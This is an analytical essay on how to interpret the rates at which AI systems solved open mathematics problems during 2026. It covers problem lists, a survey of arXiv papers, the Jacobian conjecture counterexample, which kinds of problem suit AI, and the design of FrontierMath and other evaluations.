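Two of the results didn't come from the standard procedure. One proves the Hodge conjecture, also a Millennium Prize Problem, for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. The other concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and a person edited its write-up for readability.

The second result was the most admired in the release. The zeros that matter for the primes lie in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis they are all on the centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none has real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has real part below 1/8, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier results had ruled them out only in a thin region that narrows higher up the strip.

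The theorem shows that the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis implies a bound of roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who proved the theorem would win an instant Fields Medal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem six weeks later.

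Removing both results barely changes the percentages, because each is one of 372 families. But neither result should count as an example of what the model does with a single prompt and three hours of computing. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta result took far more than that.

### The earlier 45% rate

Leech and colleagues point out that solving 372 of 4,000 problems (9.3%) is well below a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. This doesn't mean the model got worse, because the two rates are comparable only if they cover similar problems, with similar budgets and the same rule for partial results. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't mention the 45% rate.

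One model can easily have success rates of both 45% and 9%. Suppose it solves 45% of 400 problems that look promising and 5% of another 3,600. It solves 180 in each group, so its rate over all 4,000 is 9%. A company could truthfully announce 45% after the first group and 9% after both. Until someone publishes the list behind the 45%, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of problems.

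### The 100 most-mentioned problems

The lists so far record the results of running particular systems. The count by djbinder instead covers resolutions by anyone, and 32 of its 100 most-mentioned problems were resolved in six months.

From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of the problems in the same ranking, and the most in any one year was four. That averages less than half a problem every six months, close to the 0.35 that AI Impacts' older data on Wikipedia conjectures would predict for a list of 100. These two historical rates are similar despite coming from different sources, so the recent jump is unlikely to be due to an underestimate of the past rate.

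djbinder also looked at what kind of results these were. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, with 78 of 372, or 21%. Neither count supports the idea that AI systems mainly succeed by finding counterexamples.

Ranking by mentions has several weaknesses:

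- A mention measures how often authors bring up a problem, which is only partly a matter of importance. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because their theorems assume it. A deep problem without a standard name is hard to count at all.
- Large fields produce more papers, so their favourite problems tend to rank higher than equally important ones in small fields.
- Famous problems can be logically connected, so a single proof may resolve several entries. The generalised Riemann hypothesis includes the ordinary one, for example.
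- A problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions as an open problem than one solved in 2026. Unless the ranking corrects for this, it will leave out some problems that people solved earlier, and the past will look slower than it was.

The last weakness is the most serious for the historical comparison, but it would have to be very large to explain the result. Even if the ranking missed four out of every five earlier resolutions, the corrected total for 1992 to 2025 would be under 160, or fewer than five a year, while the recent pace is 64 a year. If a third of the 32 recent resolutions duplicated one another or were wrong, about 21 would remain from six months, compared with the old record of four in a full year.

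The choice of ranking changes the percentage. ProofAtlas ranks problems by a language model's judgement of their importance instead of by mentions, and 117 of its 500 places go to number theory and arithmetic geometry. A problem and a substantial part of it can also be ranked separately. The share of problems resolved on that list could differ a lot from djbinder's 32%, even if both were measured on the same day.

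### A survey of 717 problem records

The highest percentage comes from a survey of papers. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them the authors disclosed that AI had made at least one substantive contribution to the mathematics. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems:

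| Status according to the paper | Records |
| --- | --- |
| Resolved, conjecture true | 329 |
| Resolved, conjecture false | 181 |
| Partially resolved | 93 |
| Open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The first two rows make up 71% of the records. This isn't a success rate, because the survey includes failed attempts only if a paper reports them. The 103 open records can't all be counted as failed attempts, since a paper can discuss an open problem that nobody tried to solve with AI.

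The survey also has a looser standard for what counts as a resolution. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read the papers and assigned the labels based on the authors' descriptions, without checking any proofs. Volunteers were still validating a sample of its answers by hand. Two papers about the same problem could produce two records.

Many of the problems are fairly recent. Only 329 records gave the year in which someone posed the problem, and 237 of those problems (72%) date from 2000 or later. Some may have been open for only a few years before anyone seriously attempted them, so this group differs from problems like the Riemann hypothesis or the classic Erdős conjectures.

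A community wiki that tracks AI activity on Erdős problems has a similar limitation. It is a good record of what people use AI for, but it can't show how often a fresh attempt succeeds. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries using data up to 30 June and found more for formalisation, literature search and work by people together with AI than for AI on its own.

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

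It is tempting to put these figures on one graph:

| List | Rate | What counts as a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős problems in the January database | 1–2% | A solution by a model of that time |
| 353 Erdős statements | 2.5% | A Lean proof of a statement, which may be a part or a variant |
| 492 sequence conjectures | 8.9% | A resolution of a conjecture that Gemini had selected |
| About 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI | 5.9% | A full solution by OpenAI's classification |
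| 100 most-mentioned problems | 32% | A resolution by anyone within six months |
| 717 records from papers | 71% | A resolution according to the authors |

The success rates rise and fall over time. The 71% comes from papers posted between March and August, before the October release with the 5.9% rate. Sorting the rates from lowest to highest makes them look like very rapid growth.

Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent had a success rate of 2.5% on one list and 8.9% on the other, a more than threefold difference due to the choice of list alone. Anyone who saw only the two percentages, with a later date on the second, could easily mistake the difference for progress.

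Even within the same catalogue, the set of open problems changes over time. When an AI system solves an Erdős problem, the problem leaves the list, and the next system has to work on what remains. Suppose a model can solve ten particular problems out of 700. It scores 1.4% on its first run and zero on a second run over the remaining 690, although its ability hasn't changed.

Counting the problems that remain open doesn't solve this. The catalogue had 700 open problems when Google DeepMind's team ran Aletheia in December 2025 and 652 when Bloom picked his benchmark problems the following summer, a net fall of 48 in about eight months. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025, a similar monthly pace. But the net fall also depends on how many problems Bloom added, and some of the 111 had been solved years before anyone updated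 the site, so the similar pace doesn't show that AI made no difference.

### Growth that the lists do support

Comparisons within one list are safer. djbinder's is the best because it applies a single ranking to both periods. It shows that the rate at which well-known problems are solved has risen many times over, but it can't show how much of the increase is due to better models and how much to larger budgets and more people trying.

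Even without the number of problems attempted, a count of successes can also support a claim about growth in how many problems AI has solved, though not in how often it succeeds. According to The Decoder, the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem that Tao confirmed came on 4 January 2026. Nine months later, a release from OpenAI contained about 156 families of results with complete Lean proofs, a count that nothing left out of the release could reduce.

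The problems also got harder. In January, the successes were mostly among the easier Erdős problems. By October, they included the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central questions in theoretical computer science. If people respond to better models by giving them harder problems, the success rate can stay flat or even fall.

Jin and colleagues tracked the use of AI by mathematicians in general, and their monthly figures are comparable because they applied the same method to every month. In March, just under 1% of papers (50 of 5,265) disclosed that AI had helped construct a proof. The share rose to 5% (337 of 6,464) in July and 10% (445 of 4,487) in the first 20 days of August. Some of this increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI, as the Leiden Declaration had urged.

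## Which kinds of problem suit AI systems

How often an AI system succeeds depends heavily on the kind of problem. Mathematicians have proposed several features that make a problem suit AI systems:

- Few people have worked on it.
- It has a short, self-contained statement.
- An answer is cheap to check.
- The solution combines known techniques from distant fields.
- The solution takes a lot of routine calculation.
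- The field has a large literature or good coverage in Lean.

Most of these proposals date from the first half of 2026, when the successes were much more modest.

### Little earlier effort

A mathematician may need a few days to try the obvious approaches to an idle question, and usually has something more exciting to do. Daniel Litt said in a conversation with Epoch AI early in 2026 that AI makes it very easy to try "the first dumb thing you would think of". This sometimes works if nobody has tried it before.

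Erdős problems were among the first that AI systems solved, which Quanta Magazine attributes mainly to their subject matter. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, so even a weak model could solve some of them. Until May, to Thomas Bloom's surprise, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, although AI companies were paying the problems a lot of attention.

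Bloom's list mattered too. An institute in Hungary had scanned many of Erdős's papers, but nobody had gathered his problems in one place. Jared Lichtman told Quanta that the AI companies realised such a list could serve as a benchmark. Bloom had also worked out the most sensible reading of many ambiguous questions.

In August 2025 he added comments to the site, which gave amateurs access to expert readers. When Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted an argument about problem 1102 that November, Terence Tao challenged it the same day and then accepted it. Such readers are especially valuable to people like Liam Price, who says he can't verify the proofs he gets from models.

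The survey by Jin and colleagues also suggests that the list had an effect. Of the 50 oldest problems that authors reported resolving in papers with substantive AI use, 14 are related to Erdős.

But neglect can't be the whole explanation, because many of these problems had been neglected for decades before AI solved them. In OpenAI's October release, the model also seems to have done better on important problems than on the rest.

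Early models may have done badly on famous problems partly because they recognised them. Price and Kevin Barreto noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. This is harder to do with a famous conjecture, since the model was trained on many statements that nobody can prove it.

### Why simple solutions and high autonomy go together

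In January, Tao sorted the Erdős problems solved with AI into four rough groups:

1. AI alone found a short solution, mostly by a standard technique.
2. AI improved or modified an existing solution.
3. People and AI worked together on a moderately complicated new solution, with AI supplying key steps.
4. People wrote a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means, and AI helped with code, references or pictures.

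The more of the work AI did, the easier or less novel the solution was. Tao attributed this partly to a selection effect, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Autonomous runs are easy to repeat on hundreds of problems, so they suit the many obscure ones, which often have straightforward solutions. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that AI alone can solve only easy problems.

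Suppose someone has $6,000 to spend. They could run a model alone on 600 problems at $10 each, or spend the full amount on one problem that a specialist and a model work on together. The cheap runs will find only solutions that cost $10 or less, and nobody would pay for the collaboration on a problem that a cheap run can solve. The autonomous solutions will therefore be simpler than the collaborative one, even if the model could have solved the hard problem alone with $6,000.

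The pattern weakened within months. That spring, AI systems settled problem 1196 and the unit distance conjecture largely on their own, and neither result fits the first group.

### A short, self-contained statement

It helps if the whole problem fits in a few lines, because a model has only its training and what the harness gives it, without the years of context a specialist brings, including conventions that nobody writes down. For example, Price could paste in problem 1196 without knowing what it was.

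The Hodge conjecture, at the other extreme, takes pages of definitions to state. Litt told Epoch AI that it had long been safe from cranks because they couldn't write anything comprehensible about it. Then language models became able to produce reasonable-looking text on the subject. In September and October 2025, he counted 12 or 13 new papers with the conjecture in the title or abstract, all but one of them nonsense. A year later, OpenAI's release included a proof of the conjecture for CM abelian varieties, so a strong model can now do real work on such a problem.

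A short statement also doesn't imply a short proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and its compact Lean proof takes 76,000 lines. Short statements still help people, who have to confirm that a theorem answers the question they asked.

### An answer that is cheap to check: the Jacobian conjecture

Some problems have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. A system can then try many candidates, discard the wrong ones and stop when one passes the check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable 5 helped find in July 2026, is the clearest example.

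The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2), and the map (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it.

A map's Jacobian determinant is the determinant of the square table that holds the derivative of each output with respect to each input. In the example above, the table has rows 1, 2y and 0, 1, so the determinant is 1. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone locally, because nearby inputs have different outputs.

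According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original one. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative has the form ax + b, and its inverse is (x − b)/a.

A counterexample is a map with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. Tao gives one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. It takes three numbers x, y and z and has three outputs:

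- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first thing to check is the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. A few lines of Python with the free algebra library SymPy will confirm it:

```
from sympy import *
x, y, z = symbols('x y z')
F = Matrix([
    (1 + x*y)**3*z + y**2*(1 + x*y)*(4 + 3*x*y),
    y + 3*x*(1 + x*y)**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4 + 3*x*y),
    2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
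print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The second is that different inputs give the same output. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is immediate, since almost every term contains x or y. For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the outputs are:

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
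- −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two inputs with the same output are enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Within a day of Levent Alpöge's announcement of a counterexample, there were machine-checked versions in the proof checkers Lean and Isabelle. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) describe the Isabelle version in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* and note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

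Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients to choose. Their Jacobian determinant can have degree up to 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients would have to be zero. (Tao wrote 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329.) With so many more conditions than choices, one wouldn't expect a solution to exist, and Tao thought brute force would be very unlikely to find one.

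People later explained why the map works. Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same cubic once one fixes the scale of the factors. Multiplication therefore can't be undone globally. It can be undone locally if the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's roots, because a small change to the pair then moves all the roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to which factor.

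The remaining step is to cut this map down to three dimensions so that the possible inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified by calculation that one kind of cut does this, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

The best argument against treating easy checking as an AI strength is that mathematicians with computers could have tested this map in the 1990s if they had thought of it. A system can stop searching once a candidate passes the check, but the check doesn't propose candidates, and here there were far too many to try at random. Most AI results also aren't counterexamples.

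Lean partly addresses the last point by making proofs easy to check as well. The Lean community could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it. The generator–verifier gap now extends to almost any problem that people can state in Lean, although writing the formal proof can still take a lot of work.

### Known techniques from distant fields

Suppose a problem needs two particular techniques out of 100. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and a specialist who has mastered ten of the techniques can try only 45 of them. A model that has read about all 100 can in principle try every pair.

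The unit distance disproof fits this description well because it applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane. Others could then reuse the combination. Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks, Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture.

That conjecture is about how many different sums and products one can form from pairs of numbers in a set, where a number may pair with itself. The set 1, 2, 3, 4 gives seven sums and nine products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 gives ten sums and seven products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that large sets always have a great many of one or the other. Bloom's group found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The conjecture was still open for whole numbers in August.

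Public accounts of AI results also provide some evidence. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, used text classifiers to compare these accounts with human papers on the same 11 problems. The AI accounts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on connecting ideas across fields. However, some of them come from companies, which have an incentive to emphasise breadth.

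Almost any proof looks like a combination of known techniques once it exists. Litt suggested to Epoch AI that a new technique is arguably 100 different things put together. If so, there is no clear line between combining techniques and inventing them, and the claim that AI can only combine them can't be used to predict which problems it will solve.

### Long routine calculation

Computers were searching for counterexamples long before language models. Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found that they can:

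2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴

Elkies first had to reduce the question to a search that a 1988 computer could run. Litt hoped that language models would allow a looser kind of search, in which each of a thousand examples needs its own small idea and no single algorithm works for all of them.

When he said this in early 2026, he saw long tasks as the main obstacle to autonomous research, as they were to automating anything else. No model could do a task that takes a person six months. Errors compound in long arguments. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, a chain of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of being entirely right.

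By the end of the year this obstacle had largely disappeared, at least where a program can check the steps. A proof checker catches each error before the next step builds on it, and a harness can divide the work among thousands of agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis both go far beyond what Litt thought models could handle in early 2026.

The best remaining objection is that this proposed strength depends heavily on the work being routine, since patience is much less useful if nobody knows what to calculate. Litt's example of a task where code wouldn't help was finding a counterexample to a conjecture about the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold, an object in algebraic geometry.

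### A large literature or good Lean coverage

A model can learn more techniques in a field with many papers and has more ways to check its work in a field that Lean covers well, so one might expect AI use to be highest in such fields. Jin and colleagues report AI use in each field for March to August 2026. They counted it as substantive if, for example, it helped to construct or verify a proof.

| Field | New papers | Share with substantive AI use |
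| --- | --- | --- |
| Metric geometry | 305 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 6.5% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 1.9% |
| All mathematics papers | 32,944 | 5.2% |

AI use is clearly concentrated in some fields, but the amount of research in each field doesn't explain the pattern. Partial differential equations had almost as many new papers as combinatorics but less than a fifth of its rate of AI use. Metric geometry, a small field, had the highest rate.

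The table also measures what mathematicians do and disclose, rather than what models can do. Jin and colleagues note that community norms and the mix of early adopters could explain some of the differences. Based on the table, a breakthrough in partial differential equations looked unlikely, but the next breakthrough, two weeks after the data end, was on the Navier–Stokes equations.

Judgements about which fields suit AI can become outdated within months. Early in 2026, Litt said that a model given a statement in algebraic geometry would mostly look for something similar in the literature and add one or two steps of reasoning. By the summer, the field's rate of substantive AI use was above average.

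Lean's coverage of mathematics is improving too. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) mentions hearing in early September that Fermat's Last Theorem had a Lean proof. Proving the theorem requires machinery far beyond elementary number theory. Gaps in Lean's library still matter when they prevent people from stating a problem, but AI systems can increasingly write the missing lemmas.

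### Finding questions and building theory

All six proposed strengths concern problems that someone has already posed. The proposed weaknesses mostly concern other parts of research.

Finding the right lemma used to be a weakness of AI systems, but it now looks more like a strength. A system can test whether a lemma is useful by checking whether it helps the proof go through. Claude's idea of using a chain of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis is a striking example, although Alpöge had already set up the situation in which it worked.

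There is no such test for whether a question is good. Litt notes in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that a computer could easily conjecture every mathematical proposition in alphabetical order. The hard part is choosing the few worth years of someone's time. Of the 1,712 papers with substantive AI use that Jin and colleagues found, 1,225 reported help with constructing proofs and only 146 reported help with formulating problems. Some of this gap may exist because mathematicians like choosing their own questions.

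This weakness will matter more if AI systems solve problems faster than people pose new ones. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), has warned that the supply of good open problems is "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping their best ideas private, which would leave fewer good questions for both people and AI systems.

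Building a theory means choosing definitions that make later results easy to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), David Bessis gives an example from his own work. He calls the proof of his second-best theorem "shockingly easy". It takes a few pages once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier. A benchmark that supplied the definitions and asked for a proof of the theorem would not test most of what Bessis contributed.

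Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). It is hard to say how much has changed since, because the value of a new theory becomes clear only when other people use it, which can take years. For the same reason, it is hard to test how well AI systems judge importance. ProofAtlas already uses language models to rank problems by importance, but even if their rankings matched mathematicians' perfectly, that would only show that the models had learned current taste.

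### Explaining

The evidence about explanations is better. In Ding's comparison, the human papers scored higher than the AI accounts by 1.18 standard deviations on explaining methods, 0.72 on stating assumptions and limits, and 1.09 on raising new questions. The AI accounts scored 1.01 standard deviations higher on presenting the problem as resolved.

These differences probably exaggerate the contrast between AI and people. Most of the human papers can't have settled the problem, since AI sources later reported settling it or making major progress. A paper with a partial result naturally discusses its limits and what to try next. A fairer comparison would use human papers that solved similar problems.

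First Proof's referees avoided this difficulty because they judged answers to the same questions. They also found the writing weak. The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called his own prose draft an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Tao sees a growing mismatch between generating, verifying and digesting proofs. In a post on Mastodon, he describes a transition from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", which he says mathematics isn't ready for. Van Doorn says AI is clearly better than he is at doing mathematics, but the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

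AI can also help explain proofs. Tao thought that the write-up of problem 728, after several rounds of cleanup with AI tools, was close to an acceptable standard for a research paper. Exposition may be poor partly because people usually ask for a proof first, and making it readable takes extra work.

### Litt's argument for unevenness, and how he revised it

Litt's views are a useful guide to this debate because he has changed them in public. Early in 2026, he argued that research mathematics takes many different skills and that a model should be thought of as a single mathematician, good at some problems and bad at others. People take a huge variety of approaches, but there were only three or four strong models, and they solved many of the same problems. He advised against reading too much into which problems those were.

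When he conceded his bet in August, he still held to part of this argument. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said he had once imagined that a model able to write one paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* could write any of them. He now called that "definitely not true" and said the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". But he had also learned that a model could make up for missing human skills with superhuman ones, and he acknowledged that the sliver might be much larger in a year.

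By 13 September, Litt no longer expected the unevenness to last. He wrote that AI systems arguably still did worse than people at building theory, asking questions and explaining mathematics, but that universities would be unwise to reorganise around those gaps because models improve faster than universities adapt. His essay assumes that AI will soon be "robustly superhuman" at most or all aspects of mathematics.

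Later results support this revision. Between October and December, AI systems, sometimes with substantial human guidance, proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, and settled the invariant subspace problem. Specialists had worked on these problems for decades. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) could still say that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, but for proving theorems that is now clearly wrong.

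Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, thinks it was reasonable to suspect that earlier results came only from famous problems that happened to suit AI, but not to suspect the same of the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. They chose it long before anyone could know whether it would suit a language model.

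This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can solve only neglected or shallow problems. It is much weaker evidence that AI can ask questions and build theory, because people had posed all of these problems precisely before any AI system tried them.

### The strengths that lasted

| Proposed strength | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little earlier effort | Described most autonomous successes | Makes a cheap solution more likely, but AI no longer depends on it |
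| Short statement | Described most successes | Mainly helps people check the result |
| Cheap checking | Helped most with counterexamples | Helps with most problems that people can state in Lean |
| Combining known techniques | Visible in small ways | Behind several of the deepest results |
| Long calculation | Limited by errors and short tasks | A major strength when a program can check the steps |
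| Literature and Lean coverage | Favoured combinatorics and number theory | Still shapes where people use AI, but is a poor guide to where it can succeed |

Whether a problem was neglected or had a short statement mattered most when models were weak, and matters less now that they have improved. Whether answers are easy to check has become more important, because easy checking lets a system use more computing power without accumulating errors. Systems may still be weak at producing definitions and questions because nobody has an easy way to check whether these are good. Developers could try to build such a check, for example by rewarding definitions that shorten the proofs of many known theorems. If that works, theory-building could improve as quickly as theorem-proving did.

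## How to build an evaluation that allows for uneven strengths

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, where every problem had a known answer, and 3% on Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems nobody had solved. The average of the two scores would be a poor guide for a mathematician deciding whether to use the model, because hardly anyone's work is split evenly between the two kinds of problem. A separate score for each kind would be more useful.

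### What the FrontierMath tiers contain

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from 2026, estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. The rules below come from the same source.

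A model submits a short Python program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or an exact formula. It gets one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. It can run code while it works and has a limit of one million tokens. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model may be able to compute a few small cases, guess the pattern and score the point without proving anything.

This format misled people early on. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 forum post, discusses OpenAI's small model o3-mini, which scored 32% on FrontierMath in the company's own tests. As far as the post's author knew, it couldn't solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. The author had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. Models have since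 become very good at proofs, but a high FrontierMath score still isn't direct evidence of that.

### How scores rose in 2026, and what the correction changed

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 10% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

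The second row comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The other rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which dates the first row to early 2026.

The top and bottom halves of the table use different versions of the test. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. That figure had risen to 42% by 12 June, when a corrected version was released. Epoch AI had repaired 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

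In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, but only about 30 of those 48 were sound. If all 18 it solved were sound, it solved about 60% of the sound problems. Much of the apparent jump from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 could therefore be due to correcting these errors.

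The errors did less harm to comparisons between models. Correcting them raised scores across the board but left the rankings mostly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but the results don't suggest that this access raised its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. Epoch AI removed only seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see remain, and Astra missed at most one of them.

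Tier 4 has only one problem left, so it can't measure further improvement. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May that the next generation of reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four features, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes as text only, a short time horizon, easy grading, and tasks on which human experts still beat AI. First Proof gave up easy grading, and FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that human experts have not solved.

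### How the mix of problems sets the headline score

A headline score is a weighted average. If a list contains several types of problem, wᵢ is the share of the list that belongs to type i, and pᵢ is the system's success rate on that type, then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a hypothetical system solves 20% of short combinatorial problems and 2% of theory-heavy ones. On a list with 90% combinatorial problems, it scores 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. The same system scores 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8% on a list with 10% combinatorial problems.

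The mix of problems can also affect which of two systems looks better. In this table, System A is the system above, and System B solves 12% of the combinatorial problems and 6% of the theory-heavy ones.

| List | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% combinatorial, 10% theory-heavy | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| 10% combinatorial, 90% theory-heavy | 3.8% | 6.6% |

A scores higher overall than B when combinatorial problems make up more than a third of the list, and lower when they make up less. Someone who sees only "18.2%" can't recover the 20% and the 2% behind it, because many other pairs of rates give the same total. So an evaluator has to publish the rates separately and say what the list is meant to represent.

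### Choosing the problems

The evaluator first defines the population, the full set of problems that the result is supposed to apply to. "Conjectures stated in combinatorics papers posted in 2025" is specific enough that two people could independently compile nearly the same list, whereas "open problems" is too vague. Before running any system, the evaluator either samples problems from the population at random or has experts choose them.

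Random sampling needs a complete list to draw from, and existing lists are lopsided. The largest is probably the one in *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which has 12,151 records from 62 sources, mostly in mathematics. Three of the sources supply 85% of the records, so a random draw would mostly reflect what those three include. Yao and colleagues also didn't remove duplicates, and for 46% of the records, nobody has confirmed that the problem is still open.

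Most of the work in this step is rejecting unsuitable problems. Yao and colleagues screened 1,061 formal statements from Google DeepMind's library for open problems to use in a test, and kept 136. Letting an expert choose takes much less work per usable problem, but the success rate then applies only to the expert's list.

### Testing enough problems of each type

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 problems at random from a population that is 90% combinatorial and 10% theory-heavy. About ten will be theory-heavy, and a system that solves 2% of such problems has an 82% chance of failing all ten. The evaluator would probably report a success rate of zero on them, but could not tell whether the true rate was 0%, 2% or 10%.

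The remedy is to sample each type of problem separately, say 100 of each, and then weight the results by each type's share of the population. The estimate is still imprecise when successes are rare. Two successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. At $300 a problem, testing each system on 200 problems costs up to $60,000, about three times what Epoch AI spent on its benchmark run of GPT-6 Astra. An AI company could easily afford this, but it would be a large expense for a university group.

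It's also not obvious which types to use. Grouping by field is easy, but a field can contain both short puzzles and problems that require a new theory. I expect grouping by kind of solution would predict success better, but nobody knows what the solution to an open problem will look like until it's solved.

 Evaluators can at least record the grouping before the first run, so that nobody can redraw it around the successes.

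An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Fixing the budget and showing what more money buys

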